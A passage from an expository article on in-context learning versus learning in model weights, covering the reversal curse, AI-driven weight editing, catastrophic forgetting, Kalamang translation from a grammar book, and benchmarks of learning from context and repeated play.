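Training therefore makes $B$ more probable after $A$. The reverse question depends on $p(A \mid B)$, which doesn't appear in the loss. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model doesn't need a stored link in either direction, because its attention heads can find the name in the sentence and retrieve its description.

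The same pattern appears with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because the researchers didn't know how often GPT-4's training text gave the names in each order.

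The gap is smaller in later models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse, counting only facts it could complete in their original context. Letting it reason first narrowed the gap from nine points to two. On multiple-choice questions, the models did no worse in reverse. The researchers conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions but had trouble recalling it in reverse.

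The multiple-choice result has another explanation. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can recall the club from the band's name, which is the direction it learned. Many of these facts may also have appeared in both orders in training, so the smaller gap doesn't show that newer models generalise better from one order.

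Experiments that control the order still find the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, and it scored close to zero on reversed facts. When each training example showed a sentence with some words hidden and then the full sentence, the score on the invented celebrities rose to 45%, but only if the hidden words sometimes included the part that originally came first. Inside the network, a fact and its reverse appeared no more closely related than two different facts, so the model had apparently learned the reverse as a separate fact instead of learning the original more flexibly.

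### A controlled comparison

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two kinds of learning on a wider range of inferences. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of invented facts, and put the same facts in the prompt of a copy they had not fine-tuned. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with very long contexts.

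The model scored almost perfectly on the celebrities from the reversal-curse experiment when the facts were in its prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning on them. The test offered four names to choose from, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it had learned to always prefer names that had been answers during training.

Another set contained comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to work out that glon are less dangerous than femp. The model was again more accurate when the comparisons were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them, but the gap was smaller. The nonsense words may partly explain this, because the model also became much less accurate with the celebrity facts in its prompt when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

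A third set tested syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. The model scored above chance after fine-tuning, perhaps because associating words that occur together is enough to solve some syllogisms, but it scored much higher when the same information was in the prompt.

In the richest test, the researchers replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". After reading that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, the model had to infer that gruds are rony. Overall, the model did moderately better with the information in the prompt than in the weights, but the prompt barely helped with categories about which the model had read only one fact.

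Fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals in this test, and the researchers suggest that the model reached them through related facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might link eagles with birds because it has also read that eagles have wings, without reversing the original sentence. The reversal curse is therefore most severe for isolated facts, such as the name of an invented composer.

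Lampinen and colleagues also tested learning a procedure instead of facts. They made up a rule for transforming formulas that resembles differentiation but gives different answers. For instance, it turns $3x^2$ into $5x^4$. With few examples, the model did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples to the prompt changed its performance little, while adding more to the fine-tuning data improved it steadily.

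The advantage of putting facts in the prompt depends on the model. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. These experiments used only Gemini models.

### Training on the model's own inferences

The model could draw conclusions from facts in its prompt, so the researchers had it write those conclusions down and added them to the fine-tuning data. In one prompt, they asked it to reword a single sentence and draw inferences from it. In another, they gave it the whole training set and asked what followed from one document combined with the rest.

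Fine-tuning on the enlarged data brought the celebrity score close to the score the model got with the information in its prompt. It did better than the prompt on the syllogisms and many of the category tests. It also helped the model answer reworded questions about facts stated directly in the training data.

The instructions for single sentences included examples of reversals, so the enlarged data could contain the statements that the tests covered. The result therefore doesn't mean that the weights had become better at reversing facts. The model had done the reasoning before training rather than when it received the question. This is useful in practice but takes extra computation, and somebody has to decide in advance what kinds of inference to write down.

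### What remains when the context ends

When a conversation ends, the program discards the keys and values that the model computed for an example, and the weights are unchanged. Behrouz and colleagues describe attention and the feed-forward layers as opposite extremes in how often they change, since attention responds to every new token and the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's long-term knowledge, never change during use.

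If an application saves the example, or notes about it, and includes them in a later prompt, the model can use the information as flexibly as it did the first time. Word order also matters less, because a search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" will find a sentence about Tom Cruise's mother wherever her name appears in it.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) tested how much retrieving training examples into the context could help. It compares the problem to experiments in which rats that weren't hungry explored a maze containing food. The rats ignored the food, but later, when hungry, they went straight to it. They had learned where it was even though this was of no use to them at the time. Fine-tuned models often fail to learn in this way, and the paper treats the reversal curse as one example of that failure. When the system also retrieved relevant training examples into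 the context, it did better on many of the tests.

However, the researchers set up their system so that it always retrieved something relevant. A real application has to search everything it has saved, and the right example may not be obvious from the question. The models also had to learn to use what they retrieved. It helped if the training examples contained information that was useful later in the same example, much as ordinary text trains a model to use its context.

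Saved notes can help the model with a task only when they are in the prompt. The model has to read them and work out what follows from them each time, and they take up space in the context. If the notes leave out a detail, the model can't recover it from its weights.

### Writing examples into the weights

A more radical solution is to change the weights so that the effect of the examples lasts. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had one AI model edit the weights of another. The editing models were Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. In the main experiment, they edited Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million weights.

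Each editor received 16 examples of a task, such as giving a country's capital, translating a word into French or doubling a number. It could read and change any of the small model's weights and run the model up to 50 times, but it couldn't use gradient descent. The aim was for the small model to do the task with no examples or instructions in its prompt.

The editors most often began by running the small model with and without the examples and measuring the difference in its internal state at the last token. This difference, $v$, is a task vector, much like the function vectors that earlier researchers had copied between prompts. At their simplest, the editors then wrote $v$ into a little-used unit of a feed-forward layer, together with a pattern $k$ that matched the layout of the test prompt. If $x$ is the unit's input and $k \cdot x$ is between 0 and 1, the unit adds roughly:

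$$(k \cdot x)^2\, v$$

When the layout matches, $k \cdot x$ is about 1 and the unit adds the whole task vector. In other text, $k \cdot x$ might be 0.1, and the unit adds only 1% of it. Half of Claude Fable 5.1's completed edits changed at most about 8,500 of the 494 million weights.

The table shows how the unedited model's accuracy, averaged over six tasks, depended on the number of examples in its prompt.

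| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 0.5 | 42.4 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 85.1 | 89.3 |

One example raised accuracy to 72% on translation but only to 9% on doubling, where a pair such as 4 and 8 also fits the rule "add four".

Without any examples in the prompt, the edited models did about as well as the unedited model did with eight. The four editors averaged between 88.5% and 93.0% on completed edits, and between 80.5% and 92.6% when unfinished edits are included. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 16 examples reached 86.5% to 88.2%.

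When Skianis and Likas then added one example to the prompt, which should have helped, the edited models' accuracy fell by 5 to 18 points. The editors had fitted the pattern $k$ to a prompt without examples, and the extra text changed the internal state that the pattern had to match. The edited models still did much better than the unedited model with one example. A change of prompt layout lowered accuracy more. With "Q:" and "A:" instead of "Input:" and "Output:", average accuracy fell to between 13% and 31%, depending on the editor, while the unedited model with 16 examples still scored 89%.

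The editors also had information beyond the 16 examples. Three of the four added their own examples, mostly to check their work. When the researchers prohibited this, the average fell to 85.8% for Gemini 4 Argon and 81.0% for GPT-6 Astra, slightly to clearly below fine-tuning.

The small model could already do most of these tasks when given examples, so the edits mainly let it do them without examples. A short instruction might have done the same, but Skianis and Likas didn't test one. The experiment shows that an editor can move the result of task recognition into the weights. It provides little evidence about whether an editor can store a new fact, or a rule that the model couldn't follow from its prompt.

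### Other methods and the cost of forgetting

Context distillation uses ordinary training for the same purpose. The model first answers questions with the examples in its prompt. Training then adjusts the weights until the model gives similar probabilities without the examples. On the same six tasks, this reached 88.0%, but it changed nearly every weight. A direct calculation based on the rank-one change that Dherin and colleagues derived reached only 13%, although a better implementation might do better.

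A lasting change to a model's weights can damage what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Skianis and Likas fine-tuned the small model on French translation and then on adding seven to a number. Its translation accuracy fell from 69–78% to 1–12%, depending on the method.

Weight-space programming had the same problem. In one case, Gemini 4 Argon edited the model to give opposites, and the edited model got 90.5% of them right. After a second edit for capital cities, the model got no opposites right. The second edit left every weight from the first unchanged, but it made the model treat every question as one about a country. The two tasks used the same prompt layout, so only the input word showed which task to do.

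Both methods did better when they had access to the earlier task. Fine-tuning on examples from both tasks at the second stage averaged about 84% accuracy. When the researchers told Gemini 4 Argon about the earlier edit and gave it the original examples, it adjusted the old edit where necessary and averaged 91.7%. These figures come from one run for each of three pairs of tasks, and a model in long use would have to learn far more than two tasks.

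Behrouz and colleagues propose changing the design of the network instead. In their system, Hope, some feed-forward layers update often and others rarely. The fast layers adapt to new text but soon lose it, while the slow ones keep information longer and can restore some of what the fast ones lose. They report promising results on tasks such as learning new languages and answering questions about new documents. They also say that existing ways of updating a model in use tend to need a lot of computation or extra components, generalise poorly, or cause forgetting.

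### Fast and slow learning in the brain

Forgetting of this kind motivated an influential theory of human memory called complementary learning systems. According to the theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual experiences, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly combines many experiences into general knowledge. If the neocortex changed as quickly as the hippocampus, each new experience could disrupt the knowledge already stored there. The hippocampus therefore replays recent experiences, partly during sleep, and the neocortex absorbs them gradually.

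A language model also combines fast learning in its context with slow learning in its weights, but it has no built-in replay, so nothing moves from the context into the weights unless a developer arranges it. The hippocampus also keeps an experience after the person has turned to something else, which a context does not. A store of saved text is more like the hippocampus in this way, and *Latent learning* uses the hippocampus as its model for retrieval. In some experiments, animals with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas were worse at the kind of learning the rats showed in the maze, though not every form of it depends on those areas.

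*Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compares in-context learning with working memory, the information a person keeps in mind during a task. Both depend on current activity rather than on lasting changes to connections. The paper also suggests that in-context learning competes with learning in the weights, because a network that already gets the answer right from its context makes few errors, and errors drive changes to its weights.

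One of their experiments, described in a 2024 preprint of the paper, used items with two features, like the length and angle of a line. A network saw 32 labelled items and had to sort others into the same two categories. If one feature decided the category, a network that had practised similar tasks could learn the rule from its context, and its weights barely changed. If both features mattered, it failed to learn the rule from its context and learned it through its weights instead. It then forgot the first category while learning the second, unless the researchers mixed examples of the two.

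People show a similar pattern, learning simple rules better from grouped examples and more complicated categories better from mixed ones. The network also did better with grouped examples, but this is weak support for the theory because the researchers had trained it on grouped examples of simple rules. Language models without this special training did better with grouped examples too, which is stronger support.

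The competition between the two kinds of learning might also explain what Lampinen and colleagues found about arranging training data. They fine-tuned Gemini on documents that stated the same fact in several ways, and it learned more when they split each document into separate sentences. In a whole document, the earlier sentences made the later ones predictable, so there was less prediction error to learn from.

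Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) reports that errors prompt the human brain to update long-term memory, so what a person learns with difficulty may last longer than what comes easily. A deployed language model with fixed weights lacks this benefit. On this theory, the two-year-olds who chose the right object may have forgotten its name within five minutes because the choice was too easy. But the gradual account of word learning explains the same forgetting without giving errors any special role, and those experiments didn't vary how hard the choice was.

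## Learning from grammar books, rulebooks and repeated play

A model with fixed weights loses what it has read when the context ends, but the context can hold far more than one example. It can contain a grammar book, a set of manuals or the record of several attempts at a game. Researchers have used such material to test how much a model can learn about subjects its training is unlikely to have covered.

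### A language from one book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has almost no presence on the web, so a model can learn very little of it in training. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues used it in a test called Machine Translation from One Book. As *Cartridges* (2025) describes, the test supplies a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations. A model reads this material in its prompt and then translates new sentences.

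Google's Gemini 1.5 could fit the whole book in its context. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, reported that it scored 4.36 out of 6 for translation into English, compared with 5.52 for a person learning the language (Computer Weekly, *Google claims AI advances with Gemini LLM*).

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that this person was not fluent in Kalamang and rated their own translations as well as the model's. To find out which parts of the book had helped, they tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model, separately on the book's explanations and on its example sentences and word pairs. The table shows chrF++ scores, which measure overlap with a correct translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

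| What the prompt contained | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only the book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Five examples for each word to be translated | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The book's examples alone gave most or all of the whole book's benefit. Its explanations alone roughly doubled the model's score, but they also mention Kalamang words, and Aycock and colleagues found that scores rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. This vocabulary effect was enough to explain the whole book's small advantage over the examples when translating into Kalamang. In that direction, a few well-chosen examples worked better than the whole book, with less than a hundredth of the text. Gemini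 was apparently piecing translations together from similar sentences rather than applying the grammar.

Grammar did help with other tasks. In one, the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with its words in the wrong order. It did best when the prompt contained the book's examples and a list of the language's grammatical features instead of the book's explanations. The model could therefore use some grammatical information, but not in the form the book gave it.

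### Grammar with the analysis already done

Two studies from June 2026 help explain what goes wrong when models work from grammar rules. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used sentences in Xibe, spoken in northwest China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal, that already had a full grammatical analysis. One version of the prompt listed dictionary entries and every grammar rule that applied to the sentence. The other arranged the rules into steps for combining words into phrases and phrases into a sentence, with blanks for the model to fill in the meaning.

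The steps improved translation into English for most of the models, especially from Chintang. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, gained 11.9 points on chrF, a metric similar to chrF++. Pei and colleagues say that both prompts contained the same linguistic information, but the steps also showed which words belonged together, which is a large part of what a reader has to work out in an unfamiliar language. When they trained models to write the steps themselves, the models learned the layout but often got the content wrong. Evidently the models could apply rules to a sentence that had already been analysed, but had trouble analysing it themselves.

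The other study tested whether training a model on some languages makes it better at using a prompt to translate another. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 11 languages, with dictionary entries, translated sentences and some grammar passages in each prompt. One copy learned to reproduce the correct translations. Another produced its own translations and received a reward based on their chrF scores. The table shows how well each copy translated with the same kind of material in its prompt.

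| Model | Romansh varieties used in training | English into Kalamang | Five languages absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34 | 26 | 18 |
| Trained to reproduce translations | 60 | 29 | 9 |
| Trained with rewards | 52 | 35 | 27 |

The last column is an average that includes Kalamang. Training the model to reproduce translations worked best for the languages in the training set, but made it worse at unfamiliar languages than it was before training. Chan and colleagues' character networks showed a similar trade-off between storing labels in their weights and using the context. Here, the training method determined which of the two the model favored.

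Šnajdr and colleagues also trained and tested versions of the model that each lacked one kind of help. For translation into Kalamang, removing the dictionary lowered the score by 8.4 points, removing the translated sentences lowered it by 7.3, and removing the grammar passages lowered it by only 1.5. This agrees with the earlier result, though each prompt had only two grammar passages. The program selected them by how closely their text matched the sentence, so it could easily have missed the relevant rule.

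### Invented laws and altered manuals

Translation tests only one kind of new knowledge. CL-bench, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), covers many others with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Experts created the contexts by inventing material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, by altering real documents or by choosing very specialised ones. Preparing each context and its tasks took about 20 hours. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so prior knowledge alone was almost useless.

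With the context, the ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did worst when they had to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment, and longer contexts also lowered their scores. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score by only 2.5 points.

The scoring is strict. Each task has 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer that misses one of them fails. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 16 requirements would pass less than a fifth of the time:

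$$0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$$

In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material and told the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative left out an airspace request that the manual required and didn't specify which drone to send or where to send it. The model met two of the four requirements and failed the task.

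In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues found that such near misses were common. In their tests, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single requirement, and in three-quarters of these it broke a local rule, such as one about format, order or special cases. For example, a manual might require an exact warning label whenever an event number is missing from a log. A model that notices the missing number but words the warning differently would fail the task.

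Local rules make up at least 55% of all the requirements, so they would cause many of the failures even if models found them no harder than facts. An experiment by Zhong and colleagues gives better evidence. They had GPT-5.1 list the rules in the context before answering, then check its draft against the list and repair it, which raised its score to 28.1%. Neither a general round of criticism with the same amount of computation nor a list of rules from another task helped. The best of twelve existing methods, several of which search the context for relevant passages, gained less than one point. A search based on the question tends to miss these rules because nothing in the question points to most of them.

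When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 directly for the rules, its lists covered 94% of the rules the graders checked. The model could therefore find the rules in the context, but it often failed to look for them or follow them while writing an answer. Even with the list, it failed more than 70% of the tasks.

*Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach with four open models. Its system turns the context into a list of rules and writes small programs to check the answer against them. This raised Kimi K2.5's score from 15.4% to 21.4% and GLM-5's from 16.1% to 21.2%, but the weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, gained only half a point. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which are much stronger, so 28.1% is a poor guide to what the best models can now do.

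### Ten plays of an obscure board game

In CL-bench the necessary information is already in the context, whereas a player who wants to get better at a game has to find out what works by trying things. The research organisation Epoch AI tests this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game in which players explore a wilderness. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses only the opening part of the game, which takes an experienced person two to four hours.

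This part has 21 objectives, such as completing missions and unlocking rewards, which the model has to discover. The model plays ten times. The first eight are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. It has the rulebook from the start and can keep notes. When the context grows too long, usually at 250,000 tokens, software replaces it with a summary, so notes are the only reliable way for the model to keep details.

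The first results, published in July 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, showed no learning. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game either 10 or 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had reached. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 beat models from a year earlier only because they started at a higher level.

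The models' main weakness was handling fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert lost about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and could play about 15 rounds a day. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with 3.5 for random play, and played fewer than eight rounds a day. The models also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst.

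To test whether the models' notes were the problem, Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice. With the guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, and the models also had trouble acting on good ones. A more detailed guide, with a recommended deck and specific steps, later had a larger effect, but a model can follow such steps without learning much about the game.

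### Separating learning from a better start

A high final score may come from practice or from what the model could do before it began. Epoch AI therefore introduced a learning score:

$$\text{learning score} = S_{10} - S_2$$

Here $S_{10}$ is the model's score after eight practice plays. $S_2$ comes from a separate run of only two plays, in which the model is told that it must score well immediately. Both scores are the better of two plays, so an extra chance at a lucky game can't explain the difference. A model that completes 14 objectives in both runs has a learning score of zero, while one that completes 8 in the two-play run and 13 in the longer run has a learning score of five.

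When an outside audit took place in late July, the models' learning scores were either indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten plays than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. This is good evidence that some models had begun to benefit from practice. The size of the gain is less certain, because Epoch AI observed the gain of five in one of several experimental settings and now usually runs each model only five times. Changing the point at which software summarises the context also moved GPT-5.5's final score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is as much as most models gained from practice.

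For comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people with different amounts of experience and paid them $30 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out early. The rest learned the game through a text interface much like the models', and the best completed all 21 objectives. Their learning scores are not directly comparable with the models' because Epoch AI subtracted each person's result in the first two plays, which didn't count. People might have scored higher in those plays if they had been trying to, although Epoch AI saw nobody treat them as unimportant.

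After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI reported that leading models scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best person. These are final scores, so they don't show how much the models learned from playing. Astra's first results also relied on one card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure broader learning than finding a single trick. The ban is reasonable, but it excludes something a player might learn from practice, and the best human player had also used the card.

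### What the auditor criticised

Epoch AI had paid Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the test. Generality Labs praised its design as a game but was less satisfied with it as a test of learning, saying it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the models might have learned more under better conditions. The models left contradictions and many irrelevant stories in their notes, and they received no warning before software summarised their context.

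Generality Labs suggested turning off the notes or the summaries to find out what each contributed. Epoch AI replied that this would be impractical because a single play already needs several summaries, and offered the two-play run as an approximate substitute. That run shows whether more practice helps, but not whether the notes are the reason.

The auditor also wanted models to reorganise their notes regularly and to get a warning before each summary. Epoch AI refused both because it considers managing notes and coping with summaries part of the ability it is testing. It tried giving models 18 plays instead of 10, but stopped because the extra plays cost a lot and had little effect. Epoch AI accepts that the test probably doesn't show the most that models can learn. A low learning score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since it may reflect poor note-keeping rather than an inability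 to learn from the game.

### Learning on the job

One game can't show whether models learn from experience in general. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six areas, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. It shares the abbreviation CL-bench with the benchmark that uses invented laws, but the two are unrelated.

In one task, a model answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere. The model can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. A model that retains what it learned about the database should need fewer searches on later questions. Halfway through, the labels and formats change, so the model also has to detect that some of what it learned is out of date.

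Asawa and colleagues compared each system with a copy that kept nothing from earlier questions. They measured the gain from experience as a share of the points that this copy missed, like the share of missing points that GPT-3 recovered with one demonstration. If the copy averages 0.4 out of 1 and the system with experience averages 0.55, the gain is 0.15 of the missing 0.6, or 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context and no special memory, had a gain of 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results are more mixed. The table shows the gains for three models, in percent.

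| Model | Whole history in context | Notes written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 |

Notes were worse for two models and slightly better for the third, though that difference was within the margin of error. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, a system that automatically saves and retrieves memories, did as well as the whole history. The most expensive system, ACE, which keeps a regularly updated playbook, gained only 8.6%.

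Experience also helped Sonnet 4.6 much more on some tasks than on others. The model improved clearly on sales forecasting and on a task in which it received 90 radio scans and had to list every transmitter it knew about, including those that had gone silent. Remembering earlier scans is enough to improve on the radio task. Experience hardly helped on poker, where the model had to work out a strategy, or on medical studies with misleading correlations, where it had to work out a hidden cause. Models also tended to hold on to early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

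### Training a model to use its earlier attempts

Ordinary training may do little to reward a model for learning from one attempt to the next. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack. The model had three attempts at each problem, with the earlier ones still in its context, and its reward was the number of successful attempts. A failed attempt could therefore still increase the reward if it revealed something useful for the next one.

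For comparison, they trained another copy on the same games but rewarded it for single attempts. They then fixed the weights and tested both copies on two unfamiliar games. One was a maze in which the model could see only the squares next to it. The other was Mastermind, where a player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The table shows how often each copy succeeded on its third attempt.

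| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No training on games | 22% | 27% |
| Rewards for single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Rewards across three attempts | 55% | 59% |

Both trained copies had practised the same games, so practice with games in general can't explain the difference between them. The copy rewarded across attempts also improved from each attempt to the next, while the other soon stopped improving or got worse. In one maze, the copy rewarded across attempts recalled that it had failed first by going up and then by taking the bottom corridor, and it reached the goal by turning right where it had previously gone up. Nobody had given it a separate procedure for reviewing its mistakes.

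This outer loop resembles the one Wang and colleagues used in 2016 to train a network to find the better of two options within an episode. Lin and colleagues started from a language model instead, and its new ability carried over to games with different rules. Larger versions gained most on the third attempt and little on the first, which suggests they had become better at using experience, not just better at the games. The trained model with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2.

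The attempts were short, with at most nine moves in the maze and three guesses in Mastermind, and the whole history had to fit within about 32,000 tokens. The model also retried the same problem, so it could succeed in a maze by remembering which routes had failed. Earthborne Rangers requires more, because a player has to turn hours of mixed results into a strategy and keep it in notes after the details are no longer in the context.
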